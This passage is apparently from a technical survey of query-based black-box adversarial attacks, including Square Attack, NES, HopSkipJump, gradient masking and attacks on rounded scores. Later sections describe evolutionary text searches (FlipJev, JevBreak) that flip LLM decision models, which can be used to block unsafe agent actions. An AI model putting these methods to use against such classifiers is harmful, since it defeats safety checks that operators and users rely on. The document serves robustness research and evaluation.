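For a 299 by 299 color image, a factor of $d$ taken literally would mean that an attack needs 268,203 times as many steps without gradients as with them. In practice, attacks on image classifiers need far fewer. The NES attack took a median of roughly 230 steps, while researchers commonly run gradient attacks for a hundred steps or more. The theorems assume convexity and describe the hardest function in a class, whereas the networks that attackers face have a good deal of regular structure. An attacker also doesn't need to reach the minimum, because any point with a margin below zero is enough, and there are usually many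 such points.

### Random search and Square Attack

Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, does not estimate the gradient. SimBA and Square Attack both use this method, which proposes a change to the input and accepts it if the margin falls. It therefore needs only one bit from each response. How well a version of random search performs depends on how it chooses its proposals.

PGD under an $L_\infty$ bound uses only the signs of the slopes, so the attacker needs one bit per pixel value instead of an accurate number. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) builds on this with SignHunter, which divides the image into coarse blocks, tries changing each block by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, keeps the changes that help, and then repeats with smaller blocks.

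*Square Attack* gives up the fixed grid. For an $L_\infty$ bound and a budget of 10,000 queries, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full $\epsilon$, at random. Query the result.
2. Choose the size of the next square. It begins at 5% of the image's area, which is about 50 pixels on each side for a width of 224. The area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations and four more times after that, so the last squares are about 3 pixels wide.
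3. Put the square at a random position. For each colour, draw either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip the result to the bound and to valid pixel values. Because the draw was twice the bound, each value in the square now lies exactly $\epsilon$ above or below the original, unless the pixel was nearly black or fully bright to begin with.
5. Query and compute the margin. If it has fallen, keep the new image. Stop if it is below zero, and otherwise go back to the second step.

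The large early squares quickly find rough improvements, and the smaller later ones refine them, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. Every image the attacker submits uses the full perturbation bound. Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer of these networks applies small square filters across the image, and a square covers the most complete filter positions for a given number of changed pixels.

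An experiment on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, measured how much these choices contribute. With 1,000 ImageNet images and a bound of 0.05, the full attack needed 73 queries on average. The average rose to 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered across the image instead of forming a square. Replacing the striped start with random noise raised the median number of queries from 11 to 26.

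A close variant of the attack, which draws a separate sign for every pixel in the square, has a weak mathematical guarantee. If the loss is smooth and the attacker can change the image without bound, the expected gradient at the best point shrinks towards zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations. However, a gradient of zero doesn't mean that the attacker has found an adversarial example, and the variant performs worse than the attack people use.

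The following figures are for ImageNet classifiers and an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05. Each mean and median covers successful attacks only.

| Attack | Goal | Target | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (2018) | targeted | Inception v3 | 99.2% | — | 11,550 |
| SignHunter (2019) | untargeted | Inception v3 | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack (2019) | untargeted | Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
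| SignHunter (2019) | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack (2019) | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| SignHunter (2019) | untargeted | VGG-16 | 99.7% | 95 | 43 |
| Square Attack (2019) | untargeted | VGG-16 | 100% | 31 | 1 |

ZOO would be the oldest attack in the table and the least efficient, since it needs millions of queries for a targeted attack. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than attacks of this type.

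The improvement from NES to SignHunter is nearly as large, but much of it comes from the change of goal. A fairer comparison is with Bandits, a later gradient-estimation attack that draws its random directions from a smaller space. On Inception v3, with an untargeted goal and the same bound, Bandits succeeded on 96.6% of images with a mean of 957 queries. Square Attack needed about a fifth as many queries.

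The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that, for at least half of the images, the stripes alone fooled the model before the attacker had used any feedback. Some of Square Attack's efficiency therefore comes from prior knowledge of which patterns disturb convolutional networks, and a defender could not remove this advantage by changing what the model returns.

These counts are now out of date, partly because the targets were easy. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that most attacks needed fewer queries and succeeded more often against ResNet-50 and a VGG network than against two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16. Plots of the class regions around sample images showed that the newer networks' regions were less fragmented and that an attacker had to move further to reach another class.

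Attacks have also improved. Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query attacks, published up to 2023, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack was the best of those based on random search, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients from scores alone. The best score-based attack overall was MCG, followed closely by PRGF, and both also use surrogate models. Before such attacks became common, around 2022, most new methods improved either the number of queries or the success rate, and few improved both. Much of the later progress thus came from surrogates that attackers had before the first query, while the target kept returning the same scores. For targeted attacks, the boundary-following method GSBA^K has since outperformed Square Attack at 10,000 queries without using a surrogate.

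### When the gradient is no use

On ordinary models, an attacker with gradients does much better than one without. Zheng and colleagues compared PGD with NES on the same images and found that PGD succeeded within relatively few iterations, while NES needed many more queries or failed. Gradients do not always help more than scores, however, because they describe only what happens under an extremely small change, and a model can be built so that such changes give the attacker no information.

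Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Values of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the output doesn't change, the gradient is zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But a change from 0.62 to 0.66 gives the classifier 0.7, and enough changes of this kind may still fool it.

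In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking. Some used steps with no useful derivative, as in the rounding example. Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next, or ran the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

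Athalye and colleagues kept the gradient method but adapted it to each defence. When a step in the defence had no useful derivative, they ran it unchanged to get the model's output and replaced it with a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. If a defence cleans up an image and returns something very similar, the approximation can simply return the image unchanged. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They used 10 draws per step against one defence that switches off neurons at random, and reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation bound of 0.031.

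The next table shows the accuracy of several other defences under attack, measured as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the input image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
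| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer: at ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors tested it with an attack designed for the encoding rather than plain PGD, but still overestimated the model's accuracy by 50 percentage points. The second row shows the encoding combined with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Its 30% accuracy is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without any encoding.

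In the inventors' published tests, an attacker with no feedback from the target had already done better than one with gradients. Adversarial examples prepared on a different model reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 67%, while the inventors' gradient attack on the model itself left it at 80%.

Score-based attacks can also succeed against a masked model without any such adaptation. *Square Attack* reports attacks under an $L_2$ limit of 2.5 on an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes under an $L_\infty$ bound. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 69.2% in one run and to 36.0% with 100 restarts. One run of Square Attack, with at most 10,000 queries, reduced it to 2.4%. This result also limits the earlier conjecture about PGD, which rested on experiments with $L_\infty$ bounds.

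Two other defences train the model to keep its logits small or close together. On MNIST with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3, the results were:

| Defence | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 restarts | SignHunter | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Logit Pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 65.7% | 2.6% |

PGD could find the adversarial examples, but only with a very large number of restarts. Square Attack makes large jumps, which can carry it across a region where the loss is flat or misleading. Access to scores alone doesn't explain its success, because other attacks that used the same scores did badly. SignHunter was hardly better than one run of PGD on these two models, and on the MNIST model under the $L_2$ limit it left 94.9% accuracy. SimBA, which tries one fixed direction at a time, left 75.8%. Attacks that estimate gradients from very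 small changes in the input can run into the same flat regions as PGD.

This is consistent with the ordering of oracles, which concerns the best possible attacks, because PGD is only one attack. An attacker who holds the weights can also run Square Attack on their own machine, with no query limit. Athalye and colleagues likewise describe the black-box setting as a strict subset of the white-box one, and they treat a score-based attack that outperforms a gradient attack as a warning that a defence is masking its gradients.

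Scores are a stronger form of feedback than gradients returned without the loss or the scores. For example, a model that rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero at nearly every point, so an attacker who received only gradients would learn almost nothing, however many queries they made. An attacker who received scores could find an adversarial example by making larger changes to the input.

Athalye and colleagues list four further warning signs, including a single large step that works better than many small ones and an attack that doesn't always succeed even with no limit on the change to the input. Researchers have since used the list as a test that clears a defence if it shows none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list can't be used this way, because some defences mask their gradients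 without showing these signs.

A more reliable precaution is to run several different attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines four attacks under the name AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack. In tests on published defences, some of the four failed badly against particular classifiers, but at least one always worked well. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. It also lists the best known estimate of each model's accuracy under attack, since a stronger attack than AutoAttack may still be found.

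## Partial, ranked and rounded scores

NES and Square Attack both need a number that changes with the input. Many services return only the few highest-ranked classes, a ranking without scores, or scores rounded to two decimals, so this number may be missing or may not change. Attackers have found ways around all three restrictions, but these require extra queries.

### When the target class is missing

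Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat "teapot", and the service returns scores for only the five highest-ranked of 1,000 classes. If "teapot" ranks 600th, the response doesn't include its score. It still doesn't after a change that lifts "teapot" to 300th place, so NES has no "teapot" scores to compare.

Untargeted attackers rarely have this difficulty, because the class they want to push down is at the top of the list. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* relied on this to attack Google Cloud Vision. Its attack, SimBA, tried to remove the original image's three highest-ranked concepts by minimizing the largest of their scores. After 5,000 queries, SimBA had succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 25% for LFBA, an attack that uses only labels.

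Surrogate models reduce the need for feedback much further. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that used 20 surrogates against the same service. It changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. Its goal was easier than SimBA's because only one label had to change.

The targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from an image of the target class, runs as follows with the cat and the teapot:

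1. Take a photograph of a teapot and clip every pixel value to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the cat photograph. A value of 0.9 in the teapot picture becomes 0.7 if the cat picture has 0.2 there.
2. Use NES to estimate which direction raises the score of "teapot". This takes 50 queries.
3. Step in that direction and clip the result to the current bound. If "teapot" drops out of the response, try a shorter step. If even a very short step fails, loosen the bound slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
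4. If "teapot" is still in the response, keep the new image and tighten the bound by 0.001.
5. Go back to the second step until the bound has reached 0.05 and "teapot" ranks first.

Raising the "teapot" score gives the attacker room to move the image closer to the cat. When the service returns only the top class and its score, "teapot" has to stay in first place throughout. The model therefore labels the image "teapot" from the start, and the attacker's remaining task is to make it look like the cat.

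*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) proposes a different remedy. The attacker first pushes the original label out of the response, then picks a class that has appeared there as the target and raises its score. The attacker needs no photograph of the target class but can't target a class that never appears.

### Turning ranked labels into a score

Some services return labels in order but no scores. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of photo-tagging apps. For a list of $k$ labels, they define a crude score from the target's position in it:

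$$R(x) = k - \text{rank}(x)$$

With five labels, first place gives 4 and fifth place gives 0. This score stays the same through most small changes, so they average it over $n$ randomly altered copies of the image:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + \delta_i)$$

Each $\delta_i$ changes every pixel value by a random amount between $-\mu$ and $\mu$. They used 50 copies and set $\mu$ to 0.001.

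Suppose "teapot" ranks third for the current image, and that third place scores 2 and second place scores 3. If "teapot" ranks third in 30 of the 50 copies and second in the other 20, the average score is 2.4. After a helpful change it ranks second in 25 copies and third in 25, and the average rises to 2.5. "Teapot" still ranks third for the image itself, but the attacker can detect the progress from the average. The attack then treats $\hat{S}$ as the target's probability and continues as it would with a top-k oracle.

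If the service returns only the top label, the average depends only on the share of copies that the model labels "teapot". This share contains information about the margin, as a short calculation shows. Let $m$ be the logit of "teapot" minus the highest logit among the other classes. If $m$ is nearly linear close to the image, a random change shifts it by the sum of many small independent amounts, which is approximately normal with standard deviation

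$$s = \frac{\mu\,\|\nabla m\|_2}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The share of copies labelled "teapot" is therefore about $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $m$ goes from about $-2s$ to $2s$.

Outside that narrow band, nearly every copy gets the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from the share. For the 299 by 299 image in which every value has a slope of 0.001, $s$ is only 0.0003, because random changes mostly cancel out. The attacker therefore has to stay extremely close to the decision boundary to get a useful reading. Tightening the bound helps because it keeps pushing the image back towards the boundary.

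### What each response cost the attacker

Ilyas and colleagues tested the top-k attack alongside their full-score and label-only attacks on Inception v3, with a perturbation bound of 0.05 and a random target class for each image. For the top-k and label-only attacks, they used the hardest case, where the model returns only one class.

| Response | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Ratio to full scores |
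|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| Top label with its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | 234 |

At the price Clarifai charged in 2018, attacking the median image would have cost about \$22 with full scores, \$113 with the top score and \$6,500 with the label alone. All three attacks usually succeeded, so for an attacker with enough money, the restrictions mainly raised the cost.

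The 90% success rate comes from only 100 images, a tenth as many as the other two rates. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so the experiment can't establish that attacks succeed less often with labels than with the top score. The difference in the number of queries, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

The algorithms also differed, so 4.3 and 234 don't measure the effect of the missing information alone. The attack that receives only the top score tightens its bound from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of at most 0.001. That takes at least 450 rounds of 50 queries, or 22,500 queries, about twice the median for the attack that receives full scores. The missing scores forced the attacker to start from another image, but the oracle didn't require steps of 0.001.

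The label attack's query count depends even more directly on a setting. The attack needs 50 copies to compute one score and 50 scores to estimate one gradient, so each estimate takes 2,500 queries. Dividing the median query counts by the queries per estimate gives about 1,080 estimates with the label alone and about 990 with the top score. The two attacks therefore took almost the same number of steps, and nearly all of the 54-fold difference in queries comes from the choice of 50 copies per score. Later label-only attacks use labels differently and need far fewer queries.

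Ilyas and colleagues also demonstrated the top-k attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service distinguished several thousand classes, but Google published no list of them. Its confidence scores didn't sum to 1, and the number of labels it returned varied from image to image. For the original photograph of skiers, it returned labels such as "skiing" but not "dog", the target. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that still looked like the skiers but received "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. "Snow" and "winter" were still in the list, at 84% and 67%.

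Ilyas and colleagues say this was the first targeted attack on the service. It shows that their method can work without probabilities or a list of classes, but not how often it works, since the result comes from a single image attacked with the looser bound of 0.1.

### When rounding hides progress

A service can also return every class but round the scores. Whether the attacker then notices progress depends on how confident the model is. With two classes, the probability of the correct class is a function of the margin $m$:

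$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Its derivative is $p(1-p)$, so a small change $dm$ in the margin changes the probability by about

$$dp \approx p(1-p)\,dm$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. The same progress is therefore about 24 times harder to see when the model is confident. If the margin falls by 0.1, the exact values are:

| Before | After | At two decimals | At four decimals |
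|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.57578 | 0.60 to 0.58 | 0.6000 to 0.5758 |
| 0.99 | 0.98896 | 0.99 to 0.99 | 0.9900 to 0.9890 |

At a probability of 0.99, rounding to two decimals hides the change completely, while rounding to four shows a difference of 0.001. If the unrounded probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding points, a change $dp$ smaller than one rounding step alters the rounded score with a probability of about $dp$ divided by the step. For the confident model at two decimals, this happens about one time in ten.

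Rounding thus hinders the attacker mostly at the start, when the model still gives the correct class a probability near 1. A targeted attacker has the same problem when the target class has a probability near 0. A probability of 0.0001 appears as 0.00 until it reaches 0.005, which requires the target's logit to rise by about 3.9 relative to those of the other classes.

Rounding should most hinder attacks that estimate gradients from very small changes to the input. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured how much such changes shifted the probabilities of classes other than the top one. For Inception v3, the average shift was 0.00000005. A service that returned four decimals would hide nearly all of it. Yet Aithal and Li, who recommend adding noise to the scores, report that rounding them to a coarse grid works poorly as a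 defence.

An attacker can get around rounding by taking larger steps. If the probability is 0.99, the score rounded to two decimals drops to 0.98 once the margin has fallen by 0.41, so the attacker can try changes large enough to lower the margin by that much. In their discussion of noise, Aithal and Li object that larger steps make the estimated gradient less accurate. This objection applies to NES but not to SimBA and Square Attack, which don't estimate a gradient.

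Averaging over repeated queries also works if something varies between them. Sending the same image again to a model that always returns the same scores gives the attacker no new information. But suppose the attacker adds a little random noise to each copy of the image, which spreads the unrounded probability evenly over 0.005 on either side of its original value. If that value is 0.99, the score for every copy rounds to 0.99. If a change to the image lowers the value to 0.98896, about one copy in ten falls below 0.985 and its score rounds to 0.98. With 50 copies, the attacker would expect about five scores of 0.98 after the change and none before it.

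In both cases, the average of the rounded readings matches the unrounded probability. This example is favourable because 0.99 lies halfway between two points where the rounding changes. At other probabilities, both images would give a mixture of readings, and the attacker might need a couple of hundred copies of each to tell them apart. The proxy score for ranked labels uses the same method, since a label is a score rounded as coarsely as possible.

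### Searching with probabilities rounded to 0.01

Decision models are a recent kind of language model that returns rounded scores by design. A developer supplies content, a question and a fixed list of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. Software can use the result to send a complaint to the right department or to block an unsafe action by an AI agent. The attacker has often written the content, such as an email, and can add text to it.

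*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI whose interface rounded probabilities to two decimal places. The attack could append at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a document, and it excluded any word that named the subject of the question so that the correct answer stayed the same.

The attack is an evolutionary search that starts from a short seed text and makes 64 variants per round by inserting, deleting, replacing or moving words. It queries Jev with each variant and keeps the 16 best, judged mainly by the probability of the wrong answer. To find one text that works on many documents, Liu and colleagues averaged that probability over ten training documents and tried up to 5,000 candidates per dataset. They then tested the result on documents not used in the search.

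Over nine datasets, the seed text alone changed Jev's answer on 0 of 264 test documents, while the texts that the search developed from it changed the answer on 114, or 43%. Liu and colleagues had written the seed after looking at what earlier searches on emails had converged on, so the comparison, if anything, understates the effect of search.

The comparison still doesn't isolate feedback, because the search also had thousands of attempts and the seed had only one. In a smaller test, three strategies had the same seed and up to 1,500 queries for each of three emails. For each strategy, the table shows the highest probability it reached for the wrong answer, or the query at which it changed Jev's answer.

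| Strategy | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | changed at query 1,089 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Keeping only the best text so far | changed at query 964 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Random variants, ignoring the responses | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that feedback is necessary. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only three emails. The random strategy was also at a disadvantage because it always edited the original seed and so never moved far from it, while the other two could build on earlier edits. A fairer control would let edits accumulate regardless of the responses.

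Rounding to 0.01 evidently didn't stop this search. Word edits are large steps compared with small pixel changes, and averaging over ten documents makes differences of 0.001 visible. Jev's probabilities also varied randomly between identical requests. For emails with attack text, the standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.04, several times the rounding step. An attacker could therefore recover finer values by repeating a request, although the variation also hides small improvements until the request has been repeated enough times.

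When Liu and colleagues attacked single documents from the nine datasets, they succeeded on 58 of 180, and the successful attacks took a median of 1,380 queries. With labels alone, this search would have had almost nothing to guide it, because a label oracle would have returned the correct answer almost every time until the probability of the wrong answer passed 0.5. The researchers didn't test an attack designed for labels.

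An attacker can use feedback from a different application than the one under attack. Liu and colleagues developed a text on full scientific papers that, without further search, changed Jev's answers on 90 to 100% of test documents in five other datasets with different questions. Transfer was usually weaker, averaging 18% over all pairs of datasets.

### Seven models and two levels of precision

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of Jev and five other decision models. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems, and at the software company Anaconda, so they have a commercial interest in results that show a need for security testing. Liu and colleagues work at universities.

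The 240 test records came from 16 tasks, such as deciding which team should handle a complaint. For each record, the attack tried to force every wrong answer in turn, which gave 990 combinations of record and target. The attacker could only append text to one field. A separate language model wrote candidate passages for four components of this text, such as a claim that someone in authority had already settled the matter. The search then combined and rewrote these components using the returned label and probabilities, with at most 256 queries per target.

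The next table counts only records that the model answered correctly before the attack. The fixed-text column gives the average over nine prepared texts, each used once without search.

| Model | Decimals returned | Success with fixed texts | Success with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 2 | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 2 | 7.5% | 36.6% |
| strands-2B | 4 | 8.8% | 57.3% |
| clef | 4 | 16.1% | 69.1% |
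| decider-4b | 4 | 9.9% | 78.9% |
| gpt-6-luna | 2 | 20.9% | 88.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 4 | 33.1% | 99.4% |

The results don't show whether rounding protects a model. The two versions of Jev return two decimals and resisted best, but gpt-6-luna also returns two decimals and was the second easiest to attack. Both versions of Jev also did best against the fixed texts, where precision can't matter because the attacker ignores the response. Birur and colleagues had no control over the precision of the commercial services. A proper test would attack one model twice, with its probabilities rounded first to two decimals and then to four, which would be easy with the three models they ran on their own machines.

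The gain from search also has several causes. Compared with the fixed texts, the search used passages written for each record, many more queries and the returned probabilities. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of the probabilities would require a label-only search with the same budget, which they didn't run.

Their way of handling a target that reads 0.00 doesn't depend on how these comparisons turn out. An attacker who looked only at the target's probability would find every candidate equally useless and might conclude that the model was robust. While the target is below 0.01, the search therefore ranks candidates by other parts of the response:

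$$\text{score} = -20 + (1 - \ell) + \lambda H$$

Here $\ell$ is the highest probability among the other answers, $H$ is the entropy of the response (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the answers), and $\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy. If a passage lowers the leading answer from 0.93 to 0.71, the search keeps it even though the target's reported probability is still 0.00.

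Once the target's probability reaches 0.01, the score becomes the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to $\ell$. The constant of -20 ensures that any candidate with a visible target outranks every candidate without one. The search accepts a success only if this logarithm exceeds 0.20 and a new query confirms the result. The 0.20 threshold makes the target at least 1.22 times as probable as any other answer.

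The switch happens at 0.01 for every model, so even when a model returned a target's probability as 0.0040, the search didn't use that number directly. This is another reason the results can't show how much two extra decimals help an attacker.

Birur and colleagues also analyzed separately the cases where the target started below 0.01 and another answer started at 0.99 or higher. The success rate in these cases was 26% on Jev 1.13, compared with 62% in the rest. It fell from 60% to 11% on strands-2B and from 70% to 47% on clef, but hardly changed on gpt-6-luna (89% and 88%). They present this as evidence on how much the attack depends on a visible signal.

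This is weak evidence that rounding has an effect. The model was also most confident in the cases without a visible signal, and a confident answer may be harder to change regardless of what the attacker can see. The largest drop was on strands-2B, which rounds its scores the least, to four decimals.

### One model behind two interfaces

The best-known model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, was available through two interfaces. Attacks succeeded on 88.2% of targets through the Decisions interface and on 76.5% through ordinary chat with reasoning switched off. The attacker had some form of probabilities in both cases, so the difference of 11.7 percentage points does not isolate the benefit of returned probabilities.

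The Decisions interface returned a probability for every answer, rounded to two decimals. Chat returned only the letter of the chosen answer, so Birur and colleagues requested each answer nine times with random sampling on and used each letter's share of the responses as its estimated probability. If two of the nine responses gave the wrong answer, the search recorded 0.22. This gave the attacker a noisy score in steps of one ninth and required nine times as many calls per reading. The average cost of a success rose from \$0.0067 with Decisions to \$0.0478 with chat, and the chat figure excludes the cost of the model's output.

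The two interfaces also differed in other ways. The Decisions interface may add hidden instructions, and its probabilities are calibrated, meaning adjusted to match how often the answers are right. The chat prompt described the permitted answers but didn't include the names that the attack text used for them. The only evidence that both interfaces ran the same weights is that the model name was identical. Birur and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the gap to any one of these differences.

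The chat result shows that an attacker can sometimes recover probabilities that the response leaves out. When an interface samples its answers at random, an attacker can estimate their probabilities by repeating the question many times. If the interface always gave the same letter for the same input, repeating the question would reveal nothing new, and the attacker would have to vary the input instead, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their 50 altered copies.

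## Labels without scores

An attacker who receives only labels cannot see even the coarse progress that rounded scores show. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that a loss computed from labels instead of scores is a step function, flat everywhere except where the label changes. The finite differences that methods such as NES rely on are therefore nearly always zero.

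### Finding the decision boundary

The label changes at the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. Far from the boundary, small random changes to the input all produce the same label. On the boundary, about half of them produce an error, so each response carries close to one bit of information. That bit shows whether the change lowered the margin.

To reach the boundary, the attacker needs one input on each side of it. The original image is on one side. For the other, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, blend the original with random noise until the model misclassifies it, or take any image of the target class if the attack is targeted. The attacker then repeatedly halves the line between them, as in the cat example, each time keeping the half whose ends have different labels. This binary search finds the crossing on a line of length $L$ to within $\tau$ in

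$$n = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rceil$$

queries, so a thousandth of the line takes 10 and a millionth takes 20.

The line may cross the boundary several times, and binary search finds only one crossing. To find a crossing close to the original input, Cheng and colleagues first move outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then run the binary search within the last step. This can still miss a region of errors thinner than one step.

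### The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. At each step, the attacker draws a random change that brings the image closer to the original and queries the model with the result. The attacker keeps the change only if the model still misclassifies the image. Unlike Square Attack, which searches for an error within the bound, the Boundary Attack keeps the error while trying to get within the bound.

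Chen and colleagues identify the discarded proposals as a source of waste. Each one shows a direction that leads back to the correct class, but the Boundary Attack makes no use of this. Their own attack, HopSkipJump, uses both kinds of response:

1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original to find a point $x_t$ very close to the boundary.
2. Query $B$ slightly altered copies, $x_t + \delta u_b$, where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1. Record $\phi_b = 1$ if the model misclassifies the copy and $\phi_b = -1$ if it doesn't.
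3. Estimate the direction that leads most directly into the region of errors:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b$$

4. Step in that direction. The first step tried is the distance to the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the iterations. Halve it until the model misclassifies the result, then go back to the first step.

The fourth step usually moves the image further from the original, but it also lets the next binary search find a closer point on the boundary.

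The earlier model with two inputs and a margin of $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.6$ illustrates the third step. The point (0.5, 0.45) lies on its boundary. A small change in the direction (0.5, 1) lowers the margin, so the model makes an error and the attacker adds that direction to the sum. The label shows only that the margin fell. With scores, the attacker would also know how fast it fell and would multiply the direction by that rate, 0.5.

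Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so more than half of the copies may be misclassified. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average response $\bar\phi$:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b$$

If the model misclassifies 80 of 100 copies, $\bar\phi$ is 0.6. The directions for those 80 copies each get a weight of 0.4 and the other 20 each get -1.6, so each instance of the rarer response counts for more.

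This works only if the attacker gets extremely close to the boundary. In $d$ dimensions, a random change of length $\delta$ moves the image only about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ towards or away from the boundary, because nearly all of the change runs parallel to it. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the distance from the original divided by $d$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $d$ is 150,528, so at a distance of 10 from the original, the copies move only about 0.00000017 in that direction. If $x_t$ were several times further from the boundary than that, every copy would get the same label. The binary search therefore continues until the remaining interval is $d^{-3/2}$ of the line, which takes 26 queries.

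Each pixel value in these copies also changes by only about 0.00000017, far less than the 0.004 between brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only such files would round the changes away. The attacker would need much larger changes, which would work only if the boundary were nearly flat over a much greater distance.

### What signs lose compared with scores

At the boundary, it is easy to calculate how much worse the estimate becomes without the weights. Suppose that the boundary is flat near $x_t$ and the margin is therefore linear there. Let $v$ be the true gradient direction, with length 1. Suppose also that each $u_b$ has independent normal entries with variance 1, which has almost no effect on the direction of the estimate when $d$ is large. Then $a_b = v \cdot u_b$ is a standard normal variable. It equals the score difference up to a constant factor, while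 the label gives only its sign. The estimate from scores therefore weights each direction by $a_b$, and the estimate from labels weights it by the sign of $a_b$.

For scores, the earlier formula for NES gives a cosine of about $\sqrt{B/d}$ when $B$ is much smaller than $d$. With labels, the sideways part of the estimate is just as long, because $a_b$ and its sign both have a mean square of 1. But the part along $v$ shrinks from 1, the average of $a_b^2$, to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ or about 0.80, the average of $|a_b|$. The cosines of the angles with the true gradient are thus

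$$\cos\varphi_{\text{score}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{d}} \qquad \cos\varphi_{\text{label}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}$$

With 100 directions and 150,528 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.026 for scores and 0.021 for labels. An attacker with only labels needs $\pi/2$ (about 1.57) times as many directions to reach the same similarity as one with scores.

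Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive an exact result for random directions at right angles to one another. With $q$ directions, the average squared cosine from signs is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right)$$

For the same numbers, its square root is again 0.021.

The gap is a little smaller when counted in queries. An attacker with scores also has to query the current image as a baseline, so 100 directions take 101 queries. An attacker with labels already knows that the margin at the boundary is zero, so 157 directions take 157 queries. The binary search adds 26, for a total of 183. NES needs 200 queries for an equally good estimate because it measures each of its 100 directions on both sides.

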